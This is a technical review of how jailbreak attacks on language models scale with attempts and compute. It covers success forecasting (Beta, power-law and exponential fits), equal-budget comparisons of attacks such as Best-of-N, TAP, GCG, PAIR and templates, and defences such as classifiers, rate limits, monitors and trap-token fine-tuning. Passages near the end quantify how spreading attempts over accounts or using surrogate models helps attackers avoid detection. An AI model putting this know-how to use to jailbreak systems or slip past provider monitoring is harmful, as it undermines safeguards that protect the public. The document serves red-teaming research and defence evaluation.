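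Now suppose that p varies between behaviours and follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Beta(0.5, 4.5) has a mean of 0.1, but most behaviours are harder than that and a few are much easier. The share that survives n attempts is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ, which works out as

S(n) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + n) / Γ(α + β + n)]

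where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole.

| Attempts | Survivors if every p is 0.1 | Survivors if p follows Beta(0.5, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 6.5% |

Attacks succeed on the easy behaviours first, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard. Among behaviours on which n attempts have failed, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + n). In this example, it falls from 10% on the first attempt to about 0.5% after 100 failures.

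For large n, nearly all the survivors have a p of around 1/n or less, so only the shape of the distribution near zero matters. There, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) and the Beta density is close to C p^(α−1), where C is a constant. Therefore

S(n) ≈ C ∫ p^(α−1) e^(−np) dp = C Γ(α) n^(−α)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is a power law, and for Beta(0.5, 4.5) it gives S(n) ≈ 2.06/√n. Halving the number of survivors takes four times as many attempts.

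Any distribution with this shape near zero produces a power law, not just the Beta distribution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, and also proved that under mild conditions a power law requires this shape. In the Best-of-N data on 159 HarmBench behaviours, they found that the failure rate on each behaviour fell exponentially, as the formula for a fixed p predicts, while the average over behaviours followed a power law on most models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where average success rose faster. Best-of-N had broken every behaviour on that model within the budget, so no very hard ones slowed the average.

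### Forecasting from a small budget

Hughes and colleagues reported the power law in 2024, before there was an explanation for it. They fitted

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model. When success is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of survivors, so this is nearly the same law as above. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted success on text prompts at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually did very well.

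Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit the distribution of p instead of the curve. Their method, SABER, assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across behaviours and that attempts on the same behaviour are independent. It finds the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, then extrapolates from the measured success rate at n attempts:

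ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the Beta example, success at 100 attempts is 79.8%. With α = 0.5, the formula predicts 93.6% at 1,000 attempts, and the exact value is 93.5%.

Simply treating each behaviour's observed success rate as its true p gives much worse forecasts at large budgets, because it predicts that a behaviour with no successes in 100 attempts will never have one. In the example, this keeps the forecast for 1,000 attempts at about 80%.

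Feng and colleagues tested both methods on twelve combinations of three attacks, two targets and two judges, using 100 attempts per behaviour to predict success at 1,000. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. In five of the combinations, success at 1,000 attempts was above 98%, which left little room for error. On the other seven, SABER's average error was 2.3 points and the simple method's was 17.2. SABER's largest error was predicting 82.5% when the measured rate was 88.6%.

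Some of the measured curves cross. On GPT-4.1-mini, the ADV-LLM attack, which uses a model trained to write suffixes, did better than random text changes on the first attempt. The random changes overtook it by the fifteenth, and at 1,000 attempts their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM, according to the HarmBench classifier.

The formula can also be turned around to estimate the budget needed for a target success rate τ:

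N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Starting from 80% success at 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes about 1,600 attempts if α is 0.5 and 3,200 if α is 0.4, so a small error in α causes a large error in the estimated budget. (The paper states that success rises quickly when α is small, but its formula implies the opposite.) In three tests with 200 attempts per behaviour, Feng and colleagues predicted that 95% success would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

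All these forecasts depend on behaviours that are hard to tell apart using the log. If an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of eliciting a behaviour on each attempt, there is a 90% chance that all of the first 100 attempts will fail. If the chance is one in a million, they will almost certainly all fail too. After 10,000 attempts, the attack will almost certainly have elicited the first behaviour but not the second. The assumed distribution of success rates determines how many of the behaviours not yet elicited are of each kind.

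*Escaping Alignment* proposes a different distribution, in which the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve. It has fewer extremely hard behaviours than a Beta distribution, so the number of survivors eventually falls faster than under any fixed power law. The paper tested this on two Qwen2.5 models with 400 requests, fitting the curve to 100 altered versions of each request and checking it against 10,000. The new model's estimates of the surviving share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 for the Beta model on the smaller Qwen and 1.9 on the larger. The measured exponent, which would be constant under a power law, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. A rising exponent may also explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low when final success was high.

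This is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about forecasting from few queries. The fit used 30,000 replies per behaviour (300 to each of the 100 altered requests), more than the 10,000 attempts for which it predicted results. Most of the experiments also added noise to the model's internal representation of the input, which requires white-box access, though a check with character changes supported the same structure. On the smaller Qwen, the two models' predictions diverged only once fewer than one behaviour in a thousand survived, so the difference hardly matters on a test set of 400.

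### Ceilings and exponential tails

A power law without a ceiling predicts that every behaviour will eventually break. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted a saturating exponential instead, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A common form is

success = A (1 − e^(−C/c))

where A is the ceiling, C is the amount of computation and c sets how quickly the curve rises. They fitted such curves to success scores against FLOPs for four kinds of attack, including ones that optimise or revise a prompt step by step. The curve describes an attack's whole trajectory, so it doesn't require independent attempts.

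However, slow power-law improvement can look like a ceiling. A saturating exponential drawn through the Beta example's success rates at 10 and 100 attempts levels off at 80%, but true success reaches 93.5% at 1,000. Conversely, if 10% of behaviours can never be broken, a Beta model fitted to the same log will predict that success approaches 100%, although it can't exceed 90%.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a change from a power law to an exponential. Let q = 1 − p be the chance that an attempt fails, and let e^(−μ) be the highest value of q for any behaviour. They assume that the share of behaviours whose q is within a small fraction ε of this maximum is proportional to ε^ν. For large n, the share of survivors is then approximately

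S(n) ≈ C n^(−ν) e^(−μn)

If some behaviours are almost perfectly safe, the highest q is 1, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If an attack has a minimum chance of success on even the hardest behaviour, μ is positive and the exponential eventually dominates. In the Beta example, multiplying every q by 0.99 gives each attempt at least a 1% chance of success. This cuts the share of behaviours that survive 100 attempts from 20% to 7.4%, and the share that survive 1,000 from 6.5% to 0.0003%.

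Halder and colleagues drew repeated replies from Llama and OLMo models, with and without prompts found by GCG or AutoDAN. Success followed the power law without these prompts but often rose exponentially with them. Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B clearly bent away from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one. The formula with μ has an extra parameter, so it always fits at least as well as the power law alone, and a better fit is only weak evidence for it.

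*Escaping Alignment* offers another explanation for the bend. Any test set has a hardest behaviour, and once the easier ones have broken, the average follows that behaviour's exponential curve. In the paper's data, the bend came later when the test set was larger, as this explanation predicts. The same effect accounts for the Llama 3 8B result in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis. This explanation doesn't rule out Halder and colleagues' mechanism, because a good suffix could also give every behaviour a minimum chance of breaking. Either way, the exponential correctly describes the tested behaviours, but it may not hold for new requests, some of which may be harder than any in the set.

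### The fewest queries that could suffice

The curves above describe particular attacks, whereas a lower bound on the number of queries needed would apply to every attack, including ones not yet invented. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives such a bound for attacks on classifiers, based on how uncertain the attacker is about the boundary between the classes. With enough queries, a black-box attacker learns the classifier completely and can do as well as a white-box attacker.

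For language models, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, base their bound on mutual information, the average number of bits by which a reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about a hidden property T. If no query reveals more than I bits about T, they argue that finding T with an error rate of at most ε takes at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. At ε = 1%, this is about 66 queries if each reply reveals 0.1 bits, and ten times as many if it reveals 0.01. The attacker may choose each query in the light of earlier replies, but T must stay fixed and the randomness in each reply must be independent of T and of earlier replies.

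The lower bound of log(1/ε)/I queries can't be right in general. If T is a yes-or-no property and one reply reveals it, a single query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of about seven for a 1% error rate. The proof uses a standard inequality that, for an evenly balanced yes-or-no property, gives a minimum of only (1 − h(ε))/I queries, where h(ε) is the uncertainty left at error rate ε. At 0.1 bits per reply and a 1% error rate, that is about 9 queries. When each reply reveals very little, log(1/ε)/I is correct up to a constant factor.

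Learning T is also different from jailbreaking a model. In the jailbreak experiments, T is whether the attack succeeds, and the attacker changes T by choosing a better prompt. An attacker could also succeed on the first try by luck, without learning anything.

The experiments are still informative about the value of feedback. Kaneko and Baldwin ran GCG, PAIR and simple paraphrasing on seven models. For GCG and PAIR, which use feedback, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated information per reply. Attacks needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. Paraphrasing, which ignores the replies, didn't follow this pattern.

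*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) calculates how many queries an attacker needs when drawing inputs independently at random, without learning from failed attempts. If one input in a thousand triggers the unwanted behaviour, finding one takes 1,000 queries on average, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that when harm is rare enough, no feasible number of independent trials can make a result of zero successes informative. It is still unknown how much faster an adaptive attacker could find such rare inputs.

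### When extrapolation fails

Adaptive attacks such as PAIR violate the independence assumption because each prompt depends on earlier replies. A tester can instead repeat the whole search many times and extrapolate over the number of runs, but only if the runs share no information. The forecast then predicts success for a given number of runs rather than single calls.

A forecast is also meaningless if the logged attempts don't really differ. To detect this, *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends dividing the number of distinct replies per behaviour by the number of attempts. The ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main tests, after the temperature was raised to fix an attack that had in effect been repeating a single attempt. A low ratio suggests a fault but doesn't prove one, since a filter may return the same refusal to every attempt.

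As false successes accumulate, they can change the curve's shape as well as its height. If the judge's errors are independent, every behaviour appears to have a minimum chance of breaking, which looks just like the effect of a strong suffix in Halder and colleagues' model. In *Escaping Alignment*, a human check found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge on one model were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. The new forecasting model remained accurate with either judge, but it predicted the judge's verdicts, not whether the replies were harmful. Errors can also flatten the curve. Hughes and colleagues stopped some searches at replies that people later rejected, which made success on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seem to level off.

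On a live service, the provider may end the attack before it reaches the forecast budget. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's only account banned. Ignoring bans, the formula for independent attempts gives a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts, but the attacker's actual chance of ever succeeding is about 9%. Providers can also update the model or block a known prompt partway through, after which earlier results are no longer a reliable guide to later attempts.

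## What comparisons under equal budgets have found

Two studies from 2026 compared different kinds of attack under the same budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues (June) measured the budget in FLOPs, and He and colleagues (August) measured it in calls to the target model. In both studies, simple methods such as ready-made templates often matched or beat far more elaborate ones. The results of two other studies seem to conflict on whether searching over tokens works better than having a language model write the prompts.

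### Equal numbers of target calls

He et al. ran eleven black-box attacks on 200 HarmBench behaviours. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models and GPT-4o, and the judge was Llama Guard 4. Each attack could make up to 100 target calls per behaviour, though three of the attacks are fixed sets of only five or eight templates.

On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of behaviours with five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. With 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP's early lead was 34 behaviours and Best-of-N's later lead was only nine, so the evidence that TAP succeeds sooner is stronger than the evidence that Best-of-N eventually overtakes it. Some of Best-of-N's later gains may also be false successes.

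He and colleagues also averaged success over the five targets on JailbreakBench's 100 requests. The table shows five of the eight attacks they ranked.

| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
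| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM led at every budget, but the order below it changed with the budget. PAIR fell from third at five calls to sixth at 100. Rainbow Teaming, which builds an archive of varied prompts and reuses the strategies it learns, rose from sixth to third. The order also depended on the attacker model. With Mistral 7B in place of Qwen2.5-7B, Rainbow Teaming's success rate at 100 calls fell to 66.4%, which put it fifth.

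The results behind these averages differ widely between targets. With 100 calls on HarmBench, Best-of-N had a success rate of 71% on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 22.5% for TAP, but on GPT-4o it reached only 54.5%, compared with 85% for TAP. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate was 92% on Llama 3.1 8B and 16% on gpt-oss-120b. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in such uniform wording that AutoDAN-Turbo can't use the replies to choose a better strategy. This could also explain TAP's low success rate on gpt-oss-120b, because TAP uses the target's replies too.

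Templates varied widely in how often they succeeded. CodeAttack's eight templates, which disguise the request as a coding task, succeeded on 90.7% of HarmBench behaviours on average. CipherChat, which encodes the request in Morse code or a similar scheme, reached 88.5% with five templates. Only ReNeLLM, which also puts the request inside a scenario such as a coding task, did better, at 98.7%. DeepInception's eight templates averaged only 24.1%.

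The simple methods did much worse when He and colleagues tested newer commercial models on JailbreakBench, with 20 target calls and GPT-4o as a stricter judge.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

The change of judge explains little of the drop. On the two gpt-oss models, CodeAttack scored 86% and 76% with GPT-4o judging, only three and six points lower than with Llama Guard 4. ReCode's lead needs more caution, because He and colleagues built it from components that had done well in their own tests, while the older attacks kept their original search procedures. Still, ReCode averaged 70% on these three models, twice its nearest rival's average, so extra tuning probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

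Among attacks that used an attacker model, none needed both the fewest target calls and the fewest attacker calls. To reach 90% success on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of four target calls and averaged 30 attacker calls. Rainbow Teaming needed 82 target calls but 20 attacker calls. PAIR never reached 90%.

This trade-off was much weaker in another of their tests, on Llama 3.1 70B with Mistral as the attacker model. ReNeLLM reached 60% with one target call and 3.83 attacker calls, while PAIR took seven target calls and 3.79 attacker calls. On the 8B model, with Qwen as the attacker, ReNeLLM had averaged 17.5 attacker calls before its first target call. The target can't affect the number of rewrites before it receives a prompt, so the drop in attacker calls must come from the attacker model or the different set of requests.

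ReNeLLM's check that each rewrite still looks harmful also seems mostly wasted effort. Adding the check to ReCode raised its average number of attacker calls from 7 to 19 and lowered success from 81.0% to 77.6% across five targets.

### Equal computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG, PAIR and JailBroken's templates on HarmBench, with at most ten steps per behaviour. The table gives the average TFLOPs per behaviour that each attack needed to reach 50% success.

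| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31 | 21 |
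| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

Templates needed the least compute on every model. But 400 TFLOPs is enough for only about two GCG steps on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and a normal GCG search runs for hundreds. A suffix is barely optimised after two updates, so GCG's early successes may depend more on how readily the target complies, or how lenient the judge is, than on the search. Because of the ten-step limit, the experiment can't show which attack would perform best with a normal GCG budget.

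Larger model size mainly protected against GCG. PAIR kept its effectiveness on larger models about as well as the templates did. From the smallest Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter one, the computation PAIR needed for 50% success rose only 2.5-fold, and its success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 97%.

More training didn't always make a model safer. The developers of Tulu 3 released a copy after each training stage, and the copy after supervised fine-tuning was the hardest to break. Within ten steps, templates succeeded against it on 50% of behaviours, PAIR on 42% and GCG on 31%. These rates rose to 67%, 75% and 52% after preference training, and to 90%, 79% and 54% after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that the final stage made careful refusals a lower priority, but the experiment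 can't confirm either explanation.

Extra safety training on Qwen3 had mixed effects. It lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and the templates' only from 86% to 83%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Changing only the target therefore shrank PAIR's lead over GCG from 62 points to 8. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used attacks in natural language, which GCG's suffixes don't resemble.

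How easily an attack succeeds also depends on the type of harm. On the safety-trained Qwen3, templates needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% success on harassment as on cybercrime. The safety training made cybercrime and illegal activities easier to elicit per TFLOP. The paper's text lists chemical and biological weapons as a third such category, but a figure caption lists misinformation instead. In a separate study, Wang and colleagues found misinformation generally easier to elicit than other harms.

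Ehghaghi and colleagues' transfer test, in which suffixes from a surrogate reached only 15% success, has a similar inconsistency. The surrogate is a version of Tulu 3 in the list of models but the smallest Qwen2.5 in the results.

### Searching over tokens or writing prompts

Boreiko and colleagues concluded that discrete optimisation, which searches over individual tokens, does much better than attacks that rely on a language model. With every attack adapted to their fluency limit, PRS averaged 82% success on ten open models, GCG 24%, AutoDAN 19% and PAIR 13%. BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token, averaged 10%, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every token-level attack.

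Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in March 2026. They plotted attack success against FLOPs and found that prompt-based attacks tended to be the most efficient. When they compared the two kinds of update from the same state, the prompt-based updates optimised the prompt better.

In Boreiko and colleagues' comparison, PRS had the highest success rate and also did best when they plotted success against FLOPs. The difference between success rate and efficiency therefore doesn't seem to explain why the two findings conflict. The experiments differ in several other ways that might explain it.

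PRS combines token search with a fixed, hand-made template around the request and the suffix. AutoDAN starts from hand-written prompts but rewrites them, and the other three attacks have no template. Templates did so well in the equal-budget studies that PRS's template probably explains part of its lead.

The template doesn't explain all of the attack's success. On Llama 2 7B, the fluency limit applied only to the suffix, yet success fell by 19 points, and a stricter limit cut it much further. The suffix must therefore have contributed much of the success on that model. The same conclusion doesn't follow for Llama 3.1 8B, where success fell only from 97% to 96%. A direct test would run the template without the search, and GCG with the template, but the main comparison includes neither.

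Without PRS, the gap between the two kinds of attack is much smaller and depends on the target. On the six Llama models, GCG averaged 13%, PAIR 5% and AutoDAN 2%. On the other four (two Gemma models, Starling and Vicuna), AutoDAN averaged 46%, GCG 40% and PAIR 26%. The gap also differed between the two versions of Qwen3 in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests. Differences between targets are the best-supported explanation, because the attacks and the judge stayed the same across targets in both studies.

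Boreiko and colleagues gave every target model Llama 2's safety-focused system prompt. In their tests, PAIR succeeded on only 4% of behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, even without the fluency limit, compared with 79.5% in He and colleagues' tests. The system prompt may explain some of this gap, but the two set-ups also differ in attacker model, judge and budget.

The system prompt can also make token search less effective. With it, Gemma 7B often produced the opening that the attack was trying to force and then refused, and PRS had its lowest success rate on that model. The comparison doesn't include both kinds of attack with and without the system prompt, so the prompt's effect on their ranking is untested.

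**The attacker model.** *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A weak attacker model could therefore make PAIR look worse than it is.

That doesn't seem to be the main problem in Boreiko and colleagues' tests. PAIR did far worse on Llama 2 7B than on Gemma 2 2B, which users of the Chatbot Arena website rate about 100 points higher. Changing the attacker model moved PAIR's average by five to eight points in He and colleagues' tests, and by 20 points on one target in Tan and colleagues'. A 20-point change could close GCG's 11-point lead over PAIR, but not PRS's 69-point lead.

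Boreiko and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, which missed 18% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones in their hand-labelled sample. Errors of that size can't explain the difference between 13% and 82%. They could affect the smaller gap between GCG and PAIR if the classifier's error rates differ between the two attacks. No single judge has scored the replies from all these studies, so that possibility remains open.

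The median PRS attack on Llama 2 7B took about 34,000 TFLOPs, ignoring savings from caching. That is about 17 times the compute of ten GCG steps on a model of similar size. A search that starts slowly could therefore lose under Ehghaghi and colleagues' smaller limit and still win in Boreiko and colleagues' tests.

The tests by Beyer and colleagues let us roughly compare GCG and PAIR at equal computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, five GCG steps take about 1,650 TFLOPs and 20 PAIR steps take about 1,940. With 50 replies per behaviour, GCG succeeded on 46% of behaviours and PAIR on 36%. The ten-point gap isn't reliable, because two tables in the paper differ by 14 points on GCG's success after 250 steps. But PAIR did not come close to the tenfold advantage it had on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

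A small budget therefore doesn't always favour written prompts. But Beyer and colleagues used Vicuna-13B as PAIR's attacker model, and a better one might have changed the result. GCG's default settings may also understate how well token search can work, since tuning improved GCG so much in *Claudini*.

### Better prompts or more replies

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can spend it on improving the prompt or on drawing more replies to the prompt they already have. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, a later version of *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a problem of dividing a budget. In simplified form, the limit is

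T × C_step + N × C_reply ≤ B

where T is the number of optimisation steps, N is the number of replies, the two C terms are the computation for one step and one reply, and B is the budget in FLOPs. The usual GCG attack puts almost everything into T. On Llama 3.1 8B, 250 steps take about 82,500 TFLOPs, and the single reply at the end takes 3.8. Ten steps and 200 replies would take about 4,100 TFLOPs in total, a twentieth as much.

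The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and saved the prompt from every step. They then drew many replies to each saved prompt, so they could calculate what any division of the budget between searching for prompts and drawing replies would have achieved. They could match an ordinary attack with the smallest budget by drawing 100 to 200 replies. To get more harmful results, it was best to draw close to 500, the most they tried. It made little difference whether they drew the replies at the end, evenly throughout the search or in a block of late steps.

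At equal FLOPs, sampling more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. It also reduced the FLOPs needed to reach the same success rate, though least for PAIR, which already samples a reply at every step. On Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction was 2.7-fold for PAIR, about ninefold for AutoDAN and 137-fold for GCG.

Some of these gains are probably false successes. Beyer and colleagues counted any reply that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5 as a success, but in Schwinn and colleagues' sample, people rated most such replies harmless.

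Optimisation often did little to improve the prompt. Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 replies to the prompt from each step and compared its success rate with the first prompt's. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved consistently. On two of the models, AutoDAN's hand-written starting prompts were already so effective that they left little room for improvement. GCG mainly reduced refusals, and the replies that complied were hardly more harmful at the end of the search than at the start. The same was true of a version of GCG that optimises a judge's score directly, so the token-forcing loss isn't the only cause.

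The best split depends on the target. The table combines the GCG results with preliminary tests from the paper's earlier version. Those tests either sent the plain request 1,000 times or made 1,000 Best-of-N attempts.

| Target | GCG, 5 steps and 50 replies | GCG, 250 steps and 50 replies | Plain request, 1,000 replies | Best-of-N, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44% | 87% | 51% | 88% |
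| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 79% | 71% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7% | 11% | 13% | 59% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 4% | 52% | 9% | 24% |

On the Llama models, 1,000 Best-of-N attempts use less than a tenth of the computation of 250 GCG steps. Best-of-N was the better choice on Llama 3.1 and on the model with circuit breakers, where the long GCG search added only four percentage points. GCG was the better choice on the "deeply aligned" Llama 2, which its developers trained to refuse even after it has begun to comply. Sampling 1,000 replies to the plain request succeeded on only 9% of behaviours, while the long search raised GCG's success from 4% to 52%.

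The number of replies per behaviour can also change which model looks safer. After 250 GCG steps, the success rate with one reply was 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, Gemma was more vulnerable than Llama.

An attacker who plans to draw many replies can also optimise the prompt for variety. Beyer and colleagues tried replacing GCG's loss with

L(q) = −H(y₁ | q)

where H is the entropy of the first token of the reply to prompt q, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. A lower loss makes the model's opening less predictable, and the attacker doesn't have to choose one to force. After five steps on Llama 3.1 8B, this loss gave 64% success with 50 replies, compared with 46% for the usual one. With a single reply the two were almost equal, at 23% and 22%. The new loss did slightly worse on the model with circuit breakers.

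Ordinary resampling is wasteful because most replies repeat the same refusal. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a method that starts many short partial replies, discards those that are redundant or unpromising, and extends the rest. It matched the success of large-scale resampling with 8% to 29% of the computation. The attacker must be able to stop a reply partway through and continue it later, which ordinary chatbot users can't do.

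Hajra and colleagues also found that optimising the prompt alone was less effective and took more computation than searching over replies. Combining altered prompts with varied replies uncovered more kinds of failure than either approach alone. This fits Halder and colleagues' finding that success grows faster with repeated sampling once an attack has improved the prompt.

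## When the target is defended or deployed

In most laboratory experiments, an attacker loses only computing time or an API fee when an attempt fails. A company that runs a model for the public can make failures set the attacker back further by blocking replies, limiting calls and suspending accounts.

### What a deployed system adds

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards around the model. A fast classifier checks whether each message concerns biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. It passes relevant messages to a slower model, which decides whether to block the reply. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity as it writes and can pause the reply for a check. Accounts that trigger enough alarms get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human review.

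A filter raises the number of target calls an attack needs because each attempt has to get past both the model and the filter. Suppose the model complies with 10% of attempts and the filter misses 5% of harmful replies. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of attempts succeed, and the average number of calls per success rises from 10 to 200. The rise is smaller if the same prompts get past both. OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

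A filter can also change which model answers. Anthropic reports that when the classifiers on its Fable 5 model detect cybersecurity use, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A tester who doesn't record which model replied could credit an attack with breaking Fable 5 when the answer came from Opus 4.8.

Under a rate limit, attacks that need more calls can take much longer. At 1,000 calls a day, an attack that needs 20 calls finishes almost at once, while 10,000 Best-of-N attempts on one behaviour take ten days. The provider may update the model or its filters in that time.

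Failed attempts can also make later ones harder. OpenAI applies stricter refusals on cybersecurity to accounts it considers higher risk and gives its monitors more context from those accounts. Forecasts that assume a constant chance of success per attempt will then overestimate the attacker's success.

System prompts matter here too, since developers and users write their own. When Park and colleagues tried 15 role prompts that users had shared, one attack's success rate ranged from 4% to 64%, compared with 14% without a role prompt.

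### The chance of going unnoticed

If a monitor flags each failed attempt with probability d, independently, the chance that n failures produce no flag is

(1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 5%, an attack that fails 10 times before succeeding goes unnoticed about 60% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for one that fails 100 times.

Monitors also flag innocent users, so providers have a reason not to suspend an account at the first flag. If suspension takes ten flags, an attacker's account has a 97% chance of staying active through 100 failed attempts, but only a 6.5% chance through 300.

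The independence assumption probably overstates how well monitoring works, because a monitor that misses one prompt is likely to miss similar ones. Suppose the monitor flags 10% of failures in half of all attacks and none in the other half. The average is still 5%, but an attack with 100 failures now goes unnoticed about half the time.

A provider that looks at all accounts together can still detect an attack spread over several of them. If ten accounts make ten failed attempts each, the chance that none is flagged is still 0.6%. But on average six of the accounts remain unflagged, so the attacker can continue. Spreading the attack also weakens a ten-flag rule, since 300 failures over ten accounts will almost never produce ten flags on any one account. The provider therefore has to link related accounts. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who divide harmful work between sessions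 and accounts.

Preparing the attack on a surrogate avoids this problem, because the provider can't see failures on the attacker's own computer, but the prompt still has to transfer to the target. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested five attacks prepared on other models, allowing each 15 calls per behaviour to the real target. If each failed call had a 5% chance of being flagged, an attacker whose 15 calls all failed would still escape notice 46% of the time. On GPT-4o, the five attacks succeeded on 8% to 16% of behaviours, compared with 7% for sending the plain request 15 times. On Claude Sonnet 4, one attack succeeded on 44%, but the other four did no better than the plain request, which succeeded on 5%.

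### Defences that slow the search

Since long attacks are easier to notice, a defence can help by making the search longer. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, go further and try to lead the search astray. They choose 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tune the model with four aims:

1. Putting a trap token into a random suffix lowers the attacker's loss, so the search moves towards the traps.
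2. The gradient ranks a trap token as the best replacement.
3. The loss on a suffix with a trap token stays above a set level, so the harmful opening remains unlikely.
4. When a trap token is present, the model prefers a harmless reply that doesn't sound like a refusal. An attack that only checks for refusal phrases then stops too early.

If L(S) is the token-forcing loss for a suffix S, and S′ is the same suffix with one token replaced by a trap, the first and third aims correspond to the training penalties

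max(0, L(S′) − L(S) + γ) and max(0, η − L(S′))

The first penalty is zero once the trap lowers the loss by at least γ, and the second is zero once the loss with the trap is at least η. The traps also serve as a fingerprint, because a provider can search prompts for an unusual share of these tokens.

On Qwen2.5-7B, Snare cut GCG's success rate from 28% to 0%. The rate stayed at 0% when the attacker knew all the trap tokens, avoided them and ran 4,000 iterations, eight times the usual number. With 100 behaviours tested, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

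The paper's success rate for suffix attacks excludes any jailbreak that the fingerprint would expose, so its other 0% results may not mean that an attack produced no jailbreaks. One attack, called Transfer, got harmful replies in 91 of 300 attempts on three defended models, but its reported success rate is 0% because all 91 prompts carried the fingerprint. Across all five suffix attacks, 8.3% of attempts produced a jailbreak and 1.0% produced one without a fingerprint. This exclusion hardly affects the 4,000-iteration result, because an attacker who avoids the traps leaves almost no fingerprint.

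Snare protected Qwen less well against attacks that rewrite the request. PAIR's success rate fell only from 14% to 10%. The rate for DrAttack, which breaks a request into pieces, fell from 56% to 21%. On Llama 3 8B, both rates fell to zero.

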